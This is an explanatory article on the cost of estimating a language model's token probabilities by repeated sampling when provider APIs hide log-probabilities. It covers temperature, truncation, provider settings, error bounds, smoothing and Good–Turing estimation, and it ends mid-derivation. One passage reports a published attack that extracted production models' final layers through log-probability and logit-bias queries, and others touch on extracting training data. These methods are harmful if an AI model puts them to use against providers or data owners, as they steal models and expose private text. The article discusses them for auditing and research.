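# Estimating a language model's token probabilities by repeated sampling when log-probabilities are withheld

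## What does an interface hide when it withholds log-probabilities?

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or parts of words. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the largest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a query and receives text. Some interfaces also return a few of the probabilities behind that text, usually as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. The interfaces to several of the newest models return only the text.

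A customer can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same query many times and counting how often the token appears. If 30 out of 100 replies begin with a particular token, its probability of coming first is probably near 30 per cent. Repeated sampling costs money, yields only estimates, and depends on settings that the provider controls. How much a provider gains by hiding log-probabilities therefore depends on how much the sampling costs and whether it fails altogether in some cases.

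### From logits to a drawn token

The text a model has before it when it produces a token is the prefix. From the prefix the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 100,000 tokens, so each step there involves roughly 100,000 logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a number called the temperature, T, divides them first:

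pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "sun", "moon" and "star", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The same logits give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at temperature 0.5, and 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 at temperature 2. The distribution flattens as the temperature rises and sharpens as it falls. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always returning that token is called greedy decoding.

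Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before they draw. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, describe the usual order, which is to apply the temperature and the softmax, set the probability of every token outside a retained group to zero, divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, and draw one token at random. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, and greedy decoding is the case k = 1. Top-p truncation keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total is at least p. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "sun" and "moon", whose probabilities total 0.910, sets the probability of "star" to zero, and rescales the other two to 0.731 and 0.269.

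Temperature never reduces a probability to zero, so someone who knows T and the resulting distribution can recover the original one. But once truncation removes "star", it will not appear in any number of draws, so the draws can't show whether its original probability was 0.09 or 0.0009.

### Four levels of access

The most informative interface commonly discussed returns the log-probability of every token. For the three-token example at temperature 1, these are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. They determine the differences between the logits but not their common level. The log-probability of token i is zᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, which is the same for every token. If the logits were 7, 6 and 5 instead of 2, 1 and 0, each exponential and the sum would grow by the same factor, so the probabilities would not change. The missing level matters very little to the customer,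 because it has no effect on what the model writes. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose interface returned the complete logit vector.

More commonly, interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues list up to 20 tokens per position for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and up to 5 for OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure. The returned values also constrain the probabilities of the omitted tokens, which must add up to one minus the sum of the listed probabilities, and none of which can exceed the smallest listed probability.

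An interface that returns only the drawn token gives the customer a single word or fragment, such as "moon". One reply provides little information: it proves that the probability of "moon" is above zero and makes high values somewhat more plausible than low ones. With no truncation and a temperature of 1, the share of "moon" among repeated draws approaches its probability, 0.245, as the number of draws grows.

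With greedy decoding, the reply is in principle always "sun". Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same replies as logits of 2, 1.99 and 1.98, so the customer learns which token is most likely but not by what margin. Repeating the query does not help unless the customer can change the logits between queries.

### Why providers withhold scores and why users want them

Scores can leak part of the model itself. Its last layer is a matrix that turns an internal vector of h numbers into one logit per token, and h is far smaller than the vocabulary. All the logit vectors a model can produce therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions. Someone who collects more than h of them from different prefixes can find h, the model's width, by counting the independent directions. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, and the count stopped growing after 2,048 queries.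 They then used log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting described below, to reconstruct the logits of commercial models. They recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's small *ada* and *babbage* models for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the width for under $200 and estimated that the full layer would cost under $2,000. The attack recovers only one layer, which the researchers describe as a relatively small part of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

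A provider has a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities, because they help others with distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A query that returns a list of probabilities gives more information for training than one that returns only a sampled token, because the list also includes how likely the original model was to produce other tokens.

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including private emails and copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues measure this risk by the expected number of queries an attacker needs to extract a protected passage, written as 2 to the power b, so b = 20 means about a million queries. An attacker who sees only text has to keep querying until the passage appears, while one who also sees the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities can immediately check whether the next token of a suspected continuation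 is among them.

Developers also use log-probabilities for routine decisions. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a since-archived recipe for developers, has a model sort news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, gpt-4o-mini assigned 97.23 per cent to "Art" and 1.39 per cent to "Sports". A developer can have a person review any headline whose top score falls below a threshold. The recipe also uses scores to decide when an autocomplete tool should offer a word, and to check whether a retrieved article contains enough to answer a question. In the article check, the model assigned 99.59 per cent to "True" for a question that the article covered only in part. OpenAI rightly notes that the score measures the model's certainty in its classification and does not show that the classification is correct.

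The recipe's queries set the temperature to 0, yet the interface returned a probability of 1.39 per cent for "Sports". Greedy sampling would have chosen "Art" every time, so the scores must have described the distribution before temperature was applied. Returned scores and sampled tokens can therefore come from different distributions, and any comparison between them has to allow for this.

Auditors also want log-probabilities, so withholding them from attackers can hinder audits. The method that Liu and colleagues propose for measuring how easily training text can be extracted from a model relies on the rank and probability of the true next token. An outside auditor therefore needs much the same access as the attacker whose success the audit is meant to predict.

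### What the main providers expose at the end of 2026

Settings that work on an older model often fail on its successor, so a provider's general list of request fields is a poor guide to what a particular model accepts. Besides log-probabilities and temperature, four settings affect repeated sampling. A seed fixes the pseudo-random numbers that the sampler uses. Logit bias adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before the draw; OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban or force a token. Requesting several completions returns more than one draw per query. Prefilling supplies the start of the reply, which lets the customer choose where the model starts writing. In Anthropic's example, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and the reply is prefilled with "The best answer is (", so the next token is very likely to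 be the letter of an option.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to the company's newest models, tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much text the model generates for itself before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so these controls are unavailable on both, including OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting, which implies that they accept the controls when reasoning is off. The guide does not mention seeds, logit bias or multiple completions, and OpenAI's general reference warns that parameter support differs by model. mixaill76's *openai chat completions*, a third-party reference, lists all three as refused by OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2, which only hints that GPT-6 may refuse them too.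 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rules out prefilling through the legacy completions endpoint, which let customers have a model continue raw text.

Anthropic is stricter and more explicit. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call the Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, seeds and logit bias, and rejects requests for more than one completion. On Claude 4.7 and later, a temperature below 1 produces an error and a temperature above 1 is treated as 1. This restriction is recent, since *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* still listed any temperature from 0 to 1 as valid in September 2025. Anthropic has also restricted prefilling, which produces an error on Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The *Claude Platform release notes* warn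 that prefilling can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, in code that worked on Haiku 4.5.

Google's position is less clear. Google lists request fields for temperature, seed, log-probabilities and the number of candidate replies, but does not tie them to particular models. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, cites Google's migration guide on his blog and reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the sampling settings without applying them. EvoLink, a vendor and a weaker source, adds that newer Gemini models reject a request that ends with the start of the model's own turn, and that the 3.x models do not support several candidates. None of these sources establishes which of these features work in Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on 13 October 2026.

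In the table, "unconfirmed" marks a setting that none of these documents ties to the newest models.

| Setting | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic: Claude 4.7 and later | Google: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | No | Only with reasoning off | No | Field exists; newest models unconfirmed |
| Temperature | Not adjustable | Only with reasoning off | Always 1 | No effect on 3.6 Flash; Argon unconfirmed |
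| Seed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No effect | Field exists; newest models unconfirmed |
| Logit bias | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No effect | Unconfirmed |
| Several completions | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Reportedly not on 3.x; Argon unconfirmed |
| Start of the reply | Unconfirmed; no legacy endpoint on Astra | Unconfirmed | Error on Fable 5.2 | Reportedly refused on newer models; Argon unconfirmed |

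A setting that fails silently is worse for measurement than one that produces an error. If someone requests temperature 2 from a Gemini Flash model but receives samples drawn at another temperature, correcting for temperature 2 will give wrong probabilities without any warning.

On Claude 4.7 and later, Anthropic sets top-p to 0.99 by default and rejects any other value. If the setting works in the usual way, the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 1 per cent of the probability, never appear in any reply. Anthropic also puts a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text of some Claude models, and notes that on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the mark may be missing when a customer changes the sampling settings. Many published watermarks bias the random choice between tokens. If this one does, the frequencies of the sampled tokens may differ somewhat from the model's own probabilities,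 by an amount that outsiders do not know. Anthropic might have locked the temperature partly to keep the watermark intact, though the company gives no reason in its table of fields.

### What the scores add to the draws

An interface that withholds log-probabilities still gives some information about them with every reply, because each token is drawn from the model's distribution. But estimating a token's probability takes more replies, and far more if the token is rare. In OpenAI's headline test, someone counting draws at temperature 1 would see "Sports" about once in every 72 replies, and a few thousand replies would give a fair estimate of its probability. For another headline, about a mayor and public transport, the model assigned nearly all the probability to "Politics", and the runner-up was the fragment "Polit" with a log-probability of −16, or about one chance in 8.9 million. A single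 reply with scores included that number. Without scores, a customer would need 8.9 million replies, on average, to see the fragment once.

Sampling can recover the distribution only if the draws vary, they come from the distribution the customer wants to know, and the customer can draw repeatedly from the same prefix. Greedy decoding breaks the first condition, and truncation breaks the second. Models that reason before they answer may break the third, because the hidden reasoning before the answer can differ between replies. When all three conditions hold, the customer can still estimate the probabilities that the interface withholds, but smaller probabilities require more samples for the same relative accuracy, whereas a log-probability would give the exact value in one reading.

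## How many draws does it take to estimate one probability, or a whole distribution?

When sampling works as it should, the number of draws required depends on how rare the tokens are and what kind of accuracy the customer needs. A few hundred draws are enough to estimate the probability of one common token, while estimating a whole distribution can take millions.

### One token

Take "moon" from the three-token example and count how often it appears in n independent draws. Its share of the draws is the natural estimate of its probability p. Each draw adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, and such a quantity has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the count has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate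 and the truth:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For "moon", with a probability of 0.245, the standard error after 100 draws is 0.043, so a typical estimate lies between about 0.20 and 0.29. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

A rare token's probability p is easy to estimate to within a small absolute error. The standard error from n draws, √(p(1 − p)/n), is largest at p = 0.5, so 2,500 draws bring it down to 0.01 or less for any token. Estimating the whole vocabulary at once isn't much harder. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) proves the standard result that the number of draws needed to control the worst error on any single outcome does not depend on the number of outcomes. By the inequality behind that result, about 74,000 draws put every estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, for a vocabulary of any size.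 But that accuracy is useless for most tokens, because even an estimate of zero for a token with probability 0.0001 meets the standard.

For a rare token the useful measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by p. Calling it e and solving for n gives

e = √((1 − p)/(np)), so n = (1 − p)/(p e²)

The table applies this formula to a relative error of 10 per cent. An estimate falls within one standard error of the true value only about two times in three, so the last column gives the number of draws needed to come within 10 per cent about 95 times in 100.

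| Probability of the token | Draws for a 10% standard error | Average appearances in those draws | Draws to be within 10% with about 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 3,457 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 | 38,032 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 100 | 383,776 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | 100 | 3.84 million |

Estimating a rare token's probability with a 10 per cent standard error takes about 100 appearances of the token, so the number of draws needed is roughly inversely proportional to its probability. In OpenAI's headline test, "Sports" had a probability of 1.39 per cent and would take about 7,100 draws. "Polit", the fragment with a log-probability of −16, would take about 890 million.

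### Why a log-probability needs relative accuracy

The error in an estimated log-probability is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. An estimate that is 10 per cent too high therefore makes the log-probability 0.095 too high, whether the token's true probability is 0.5 or 0.0001. A fixed absolute error has a larger effect when the true probability is small. Estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes the log-probability by 0.02, but estimating 0.001 instead of 0.011 changes it by 2.4.

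Errors of that second kind also affect estimates for longer texts. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and one badly estimated rare token can outweigh dozens of good estimates. How much this matters depends on the use. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) tests whether a particular model wrote a text, using the average log-probability of the text's tokens. Replacing exact probabilities with estimates from 1,000 samples gave nearly the same detection performance in most settings, though the paper notes that some may need more. It probably helps that text written by a model consists mostly of tokens to which the model gives fairly high probability.

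### Tokens that never appear

A token that appears in none of the n draws gets an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. This can happen to any token with a probability p below 1, since the chance of missing it in every draw is (1 − p)ⁿ. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) met the same problem in fitting computer simulations of human and animal behaviour. In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, they point out that the logarithm of an outcome's share of the draws has infinite bias for any fixed number of draws, because any chance of getting minus infinity, however small, makes the average minus infinity.

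If a token never appears in n draws, the zero count still gives an upper bound on its probability p. The chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three). After 1,000 draws without the token, its probability is probably below 0.003 and its log-probability below −5.8. The draws don't give a lower bound, so the log-probability could be −6 or −60.

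Many calculations need a single number rather than a bound, and smoothing provides one by adjusting the counts. It adds a constant γ to the count of every token in a vocabulary of K tokens, so a token seen m times in n draws gets the estimate (m + γ)/(n + Kγ). Setting γ = 1 gives the Laplace estimator, and γ = ½ gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, traces the Laplace estimator to Laplace's treatise on probability and notes that it equals the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior over all distributions on the K outcomes.

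That prior poorly describes a language model's next-token probabilities after a typical prefix, which makes the smoothed estimates less accurate. Suppose a customer draws 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and "Sun" appears 665 times while some other token never appears.

| Rule | Estimate for "sun" | Log-probability of the unseen token | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
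| Raw share | 0.665 | Minus infinity | An unseen token is impossible |
| Add 1 to every token | 0.0066 | −11.5 | All distributions were equally plausible beforehand |
| Add ½ to every token | 0.013 | −11.5 | Uneven distributions were somewhat more plausible |
| (m + 1)/(n + 1) | 0.665 | −6.9 | One further draw would have been the token in question |
| Add 0.000001 to the share | 0.665 | −13.8 | An unseen token has the probability that the analyst chose |

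Adding one to every count adds 100,000 imaginary observations to the 1,000 real ones and reduces the estimate for "sun" by a factor of 100. The rules in the last two rows leave the estimate for "sun" alone, but they treat each token separately, so the estimates for the whole vocabulary no longer add up to 1. Van Opheusden and colleagues discuss the rule (m + 1)/(n + 1) as a common fix. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) add a small constant before taking the logarithm.

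Niu and colleagues make 100 draws per word on open models but, to control the cost, only 10 on a benchmark that includes commercial ones. With 10 draws, a word with a probability of 0.01 has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing. Counting only exact matches would then give most rare words the same score, set by the constant, so Niu and colleagues also give a word partial credit when words of similar meaning appear.

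Van Opheusden and colleagues prefer a method that needs no invented counts, which is to continue drawing until the token appears. If it first appears on draw K, the estimate of ln p is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if K is 1. The wait lasts longer than k draws with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average of this estimate is minus the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over all k, which is the standard series for ln p. The estimate therefore has no bias. That is valuable when someone adds up the log-probabilities of many tokens, because random errors partly cancel in a sum while biases accumulate.

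The log-probability estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of up to 1.28, equivalent to a factor of 3.6 in the probability. Reducing this to 0.1 for a rare token takes about 165 runs averaging 1/p draws each, whereas simple counting needs about 100/p draws for a 10 per cent error. Removing the bias therefore takes about two-thirds more draws, and the customer can't know in advance how long a run will last.

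### Why 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ look the same

When a token's true probability is far below 1/n, its share of n draws is almost always zero, so counting can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes this observation in a study of three small language models. The study fed each model random inputs, always took the top-scoring token, and estimated how often that token would be a given target. The randomness came from the inputs rather than the sampler, but the arithmetic of counting is the same.

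With their budget of 65,536 model runs, an output with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would appear at least once in about one of every 150,000 experiments, and one with probability 10⁻²⁰ in about one of every 1.5 quadrillion. In practice an experimenter would record zero for both. Telling them apart would take about 30 billion runs, which would give the more probable output a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

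For their experiment, Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, says that plain sampling on the smaller budget of 65,536 runs almost never produces a non-zero estimate. This is right for most of the range but slightly too strong for the top, where that many runs would produce at least one hit 48 per cent of the time.

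The researchers scored estimates by their ratio to the truth, since under squared error 10⁻¹⁰ would count as an excellent estimate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Their two better methods searched for inputs that made the target output more likely, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail. All four did better than plain sampling, but they used gradients, logits or internal activations, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

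### The whole distribution

Total variation distance summarizes the error in an estimate of the whole next-token distribution as one number. It is half the sum, over all tokens, of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. It also equals the largest error in the probability of any group of tokens, so at a distance of 0.05, the estimated probability that the next token is a verb is off by at most 5 percentage points.

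Canonne derives a bound on the average distance in two steps. For a single token, the average absolute error can't exceed the standard error, because an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. Adding up the standard errors and halving the sum gives

average distance ≤ ½ Σᵢ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n)

For a distribution with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three values of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) are 0.458, 0.400 and 0.300, and half their sum is 0.579. The bound falls to 0.05 when √n = 0.579/0.05, which gives about 134 draws. For a flat distribution over 100,000 tokens, each value is only 0.00316, but half their sum is 158, so the bound falls to 0.05 after about 10 million draws. When every token appears many times, the true average distance is about 80 per cent of the bound, so the number of draws needed is closer to 85 in the first case and 6.4 million in the second.

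Canonne also states that learning any distribution over k outcomes to within a distance ε takes a number of draws proportional to k/ε², plus more for high confidence. One of the proofs shows that the distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of draws is at least the larger of k/ε² and (2/ε²) ln(2/δ). For a distance of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 40 million draws for 100,000 tokens. For three tokens it is about 2,950, because the confidence term is then the larger of the two. In the worst case, no other way of processing the draws can reduce the number needed by more than a constant factor.

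The worst case is close to a flat distribution, which a language model rarely produces. More often, a few tokens hold most of the probability and thousands share the rest. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) measures the effective size of a distribution by its half-norm, which is found by adding the square roots of the probabilities and squaring the total. A flat distribution over 100,000 tokens has a half-norm of 100,000, while three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a half-norm of 2.6. If one token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the half-norm is about 1,060, and reaching a distance of 0.05 takes at most about 106,000 draws.

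In that last example, the error is spread very unevenly across the tokens. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Berend and Kontorovich that splits the tokens by their probability. Each token with a probability below 1/n adds its full probability to the bound, while each more common token adds only ordinary sampling error. After 1,000 draws the bound is 0.115, of which the 10,000 rare tokens account for 0.1. The customer has learned the leading token's probability well but almost nothing about how the remaining probability is divided. Reducing the distance much further takes tens of thousands of draws, because each rare token appears only about once in 100,000 draws, but a customer who cares only about the leading token can stop long before that.

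The customer doesn't know the true half-norm in advance, but Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that uses only the observed shares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most the sum of the shares' square roots, divided by √n, plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Counts of 665, 245 and 90 in 1,000 draws give a bound of 0.051 plus 0.129, or 0.18, at 95 per cent confidence. The typical distance for such a distribution is below 0.02, so the bound is very cautious for small samples. However, it requires no assumptions about the vocabulary or the shape of the distribution.

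### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence is harder

Total variation gives little weight to rare tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives them much more, and researchers who train and evaluate language models use it widely because of its link to prediction error. For a true distribution p and an estimate q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from the model, of the true log-probability minus the estimated one. It is infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to a token that the model can produce. Missing a token with probability 0.0001 adds at most 0.0001 to the total variation distance, but it makes the KL divergence of the raw shares infinite. Canonne observes that no finite number of draws can guarantee a finite divergence for raw shares, because the true distribution may contain a token so rare that it never appears in the draws.

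With the best smoothing, the average KL divergence for K tokens and n draws is about (K − 1)/(2n) in the worst case, according to an earlier result cited in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025). For 100,000 tokens and 10 million draws, that is 0.005. Keeping the divergence small with high confidence is harder than keeping its average small. The square of the total variation distance falls in proportion to (K + ln(1/δ))/n, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For KL divergence, van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that the ln(1/δ) term must be multiplied by an extra factor of ln K, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. Mourtada shows that a form of Laplace smoothing, with more smoothing when δ is very small, reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

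Mourtada's explanation of the extra factor carries over to tokens. Suppose that 1,000 draws all produce "sun". The model may give "sun" a probability of 1, or it may give it 0.997 and give the other 0.003 to a single token that was never drawn. An estimate that is good in the first case must reserve very little probability for other tokens. In the second case, the draws don't show which of the 99,999 other tokens holds the 0.003, so the reserve has to be spread equally over all of them. Even if the reserve were exactly 0.003, the estimate for the token that holds it would be about 100,000 times too small, and its log-probability would be off by 11.5. This adds 0.035 to the KL divergence but less than 0.003 to the total variation.

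For a nearly flat distribution over 100,000 tokens, the factor does not matter in practice, because K is much larger than the term the factor multiplies. It matters when only a few tokens are likely, as is usual for a language model. Mourtada proves that if s of d tokens have positive probability and nobody knows which, no method can guarantee a KL divergence that falls faster than a constant times s ln(ed/s)/n, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For 10 tokens out of 100,000, the logarithm is about 10, and this penalty comes entirely from not knowing which tokens are possible.

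Raw shares do work for KL divergence if no token is too rare. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove this for distributions in which every probability is at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n. For 100,000 tokens and 95 per cent confidence, the rarest token must then appear about 464 times on average. If that token is as rare as "Polit", this takes about 4 billion draws. The constant 32 comes from the proof and is probably larger than necessary, but even a tenth of it would require about 400 million draws, which is still far too many to be practical.

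### How much probability is still unseen

The rule of three applies to one token that the customer has named in advance. Applying it to all the unseen tokens together can be misleading. After 1,000 draws from a flat distribution over 100,000 tokens, each unseen token has a probability of 0.00001, far below the bound of 0.003, but together they hold about 99 per cent of the probability. Statisticians call this total the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) dates the problem of estimating it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

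Their estimate is remarkably simple: divide the number of tokens that appeared exactly once by the number of draws. Suppose that 20 draws produced these counts:

| Token | sun | moon | star | sky | dawn | light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three tokens appeared exactly once in the 20 draws, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/20, or 15 per cent. If we compare each draw with the other 19, only "sky", "dawn" and "light" do not appear among the others. A 21st draw should therefore have about a 3 in 20 chance of producing a new token.

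The argument is exact on average if the estimate from n + 1 draws is used for the missing mass after n draws. A token with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Summing over all tokens and dividing by n + 1 gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is the average total probability of the tokens that n draws miss. *Forking* (2026) applies this identity to the tokens that follow a given context in training text, and notes that without the shift, the estimate from n draws describes the missing mass after n − 1 draws. With a single draw, the estimate is always 1.

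The same approach corrects the shares of tokens that did appear. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives a general formula in which the tokens that appeared i times have a combined probability of (i + 1) times the number of tokens that appeared i + 1 times, divided by the number of draws. In the example, only "star" appeared twice, so the three tokens that appeared once have a combined probability of about 2 × 1/20, or 10 per cent. That is 3.3 per cent each, compared with raw shares of 5 per cent. The estimates are lower because, when many tokens are rare, the ones that happen to appear in a small sample mostly have raw shares above their true probabilities. With so few counts, the figures are rough and don't add up exactly.

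The missing mass becomes fairly predictable with more draws. A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that after 1,000 draws, the missing mass exceeds its average by more than 0.055 at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. In the example with one token at 0.9 and 10,000 rare ones, 1,000 draws would produce about 100 rare tokens, nearly all of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate would be close to 0.1, and the true missing mass would be 0.099.

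So 1,000 draws can measure the total probability of a tail even when very few of its tokens appear. But Good–Turing doesn't show how to divide the missing 0.1 among the unseen tokens, so a customer who wants the log-probability of one of them can only put an upper bound on it with the rule of three.

### A tail that the sampler has removed

All of these methods estimate the distribution that the sampler draws from, which differs from the one the model computed if the sampler truncates. If a top-p of 0.9 removes "star" from the three-token example, any other model that loses "star" to the same cut and has the same ratio of "sun" to "moon" would produce draws with the same statistics. We therefore can't determine how probable "star" was from any number of draws.

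Customers may be unable to avoid this truncation. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study that treats language models as random samplers, leaves settings such as temperature and top-k at their defaults because most users don't change them and often can't. If Anthropic's fixed top-p of 0.99 works in the usual way, rescaling raises the log-probability of each remaining token by at most 0.01, a tenth of the error in an estimate accurate to 10 per cent, so truncation hardly matters for common tokens. But for OpenAI's headline about a mayor, a sampler with the same setting would keep only "Politics". "Polit", which takes 8.9 million draws on average to appear without truncation, would never appear.

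How serious the truncation error looks depends on the measure. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the truncated one equals the probability that the sampler removed, so at a top-p of 0.99 it is at most 0.01. The KL divergence KL(model ‖ truncated) is infinite, because the truncated distribution gives zero probability to tokens that have positive probability under the model. More draws bring the customer's estimate closer to the truncated distribution but don't change either figure.

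Top-k truncation with an unknown k can distort the estimated probabilities of even common tokens. If a sampler kept 50 tokens of a flat distribution over 100,000, it would discard 99.95 per cent of the probability and multiply each remaining token's share by 2,000. After 10,000 draws, each remaining token would have appeared about 200 times. No token would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be zero. That is correct for the truncated distribution, but it misses the 99.95 per cent that the model assigns to the discarded tokens.

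Smoothing would hide the truncation, because it gives a removed token a positive estimate that depends only on the smoothing rule and the number of draws. Drawing until a removed token appears would never end. A customer who gives up after a million draws without seeing a token knows that the sampler produces it less than about three times in a million, but not whether the model gives it such a low probability or the sampler has removed it. If many tokens each appeared in around 1 per cent of draws and none appeared less often, that would suggest truncation. The customer could estimate the missing tokens' probabilities only by changing the setting that excludes them.

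## How does control over temperature change the cost?

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens appear more often. Temperature divides every logit by the same known number, so a customer can correct for the change afterwards. For a very rare token, this can reduce the number of draws needed from millions to tens of thousands. The reduction is smaller when thousands of other tokens also become more likely, and a customer can't use this method if the provider fixes the temperature.

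### Converting counts from one temperature to another

Let d be the gap between the logits of tokens A and B. At temperature T, A is exp(d/T) times as likely as B, because the sum in the softmax formula cancels when we divide one probability by the other. The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is therefore d/T. If A appears n_A times and B appears n_B times, the estimated gap is

d = T ln(n_A/n_B)

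In the example with "sun", "moon" and "star", 1,000 draws at temperature 2 produce "sun" about 506 times and "star" about 186 times. The logarithm of 506/186 is 1.00, and doubling it gives the true gap of 2 between their log-probabilities.

To convert shares sampled at temperature T to temperature 1, the customer raises each share to the power T and divides by the sum of the results. The shares at temperature 2 are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Their squares, divided by the sum of the squares, give the probabilities at temperature 1, which are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The conversion requires the shares of all tokens that contribute significantly to the total. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) states that converting log-probabilities likewise requires the values for the complete vocabulary.

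The ratio between two tokens' probabilities doesn't depend on the other tokens, so a customer can study a few tokens on their own. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for questions that a model answers with a rating from 0 to 5. It uses one set of log-probabilities to compute the relative probabilities of the six digits at several temperatures, and plots the results beside direct samples.

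Two sets of draws are enough to estimate the log-probability of a rare token B. A few hundred draws at temperature 1 give the probability p_A of a common token A, and draws at a higher temperature give the gap d between A and B. The log-probability of B is then ln p_A − d.

### The best temperature for two tokens

Suppose that A and B are the only tokens, and A has probability q at temperature T. The share of A in n draws has variance q(1 − q)/n. A small error in the share causes an error 1/(q(1 − q)) times as large in the log-odds, so the log-odds have variance 1/(nq(1 − q)). Multiplying the log-odds by T multiplies their standard error by T. Setting the result equal to a target s and solving for n gives

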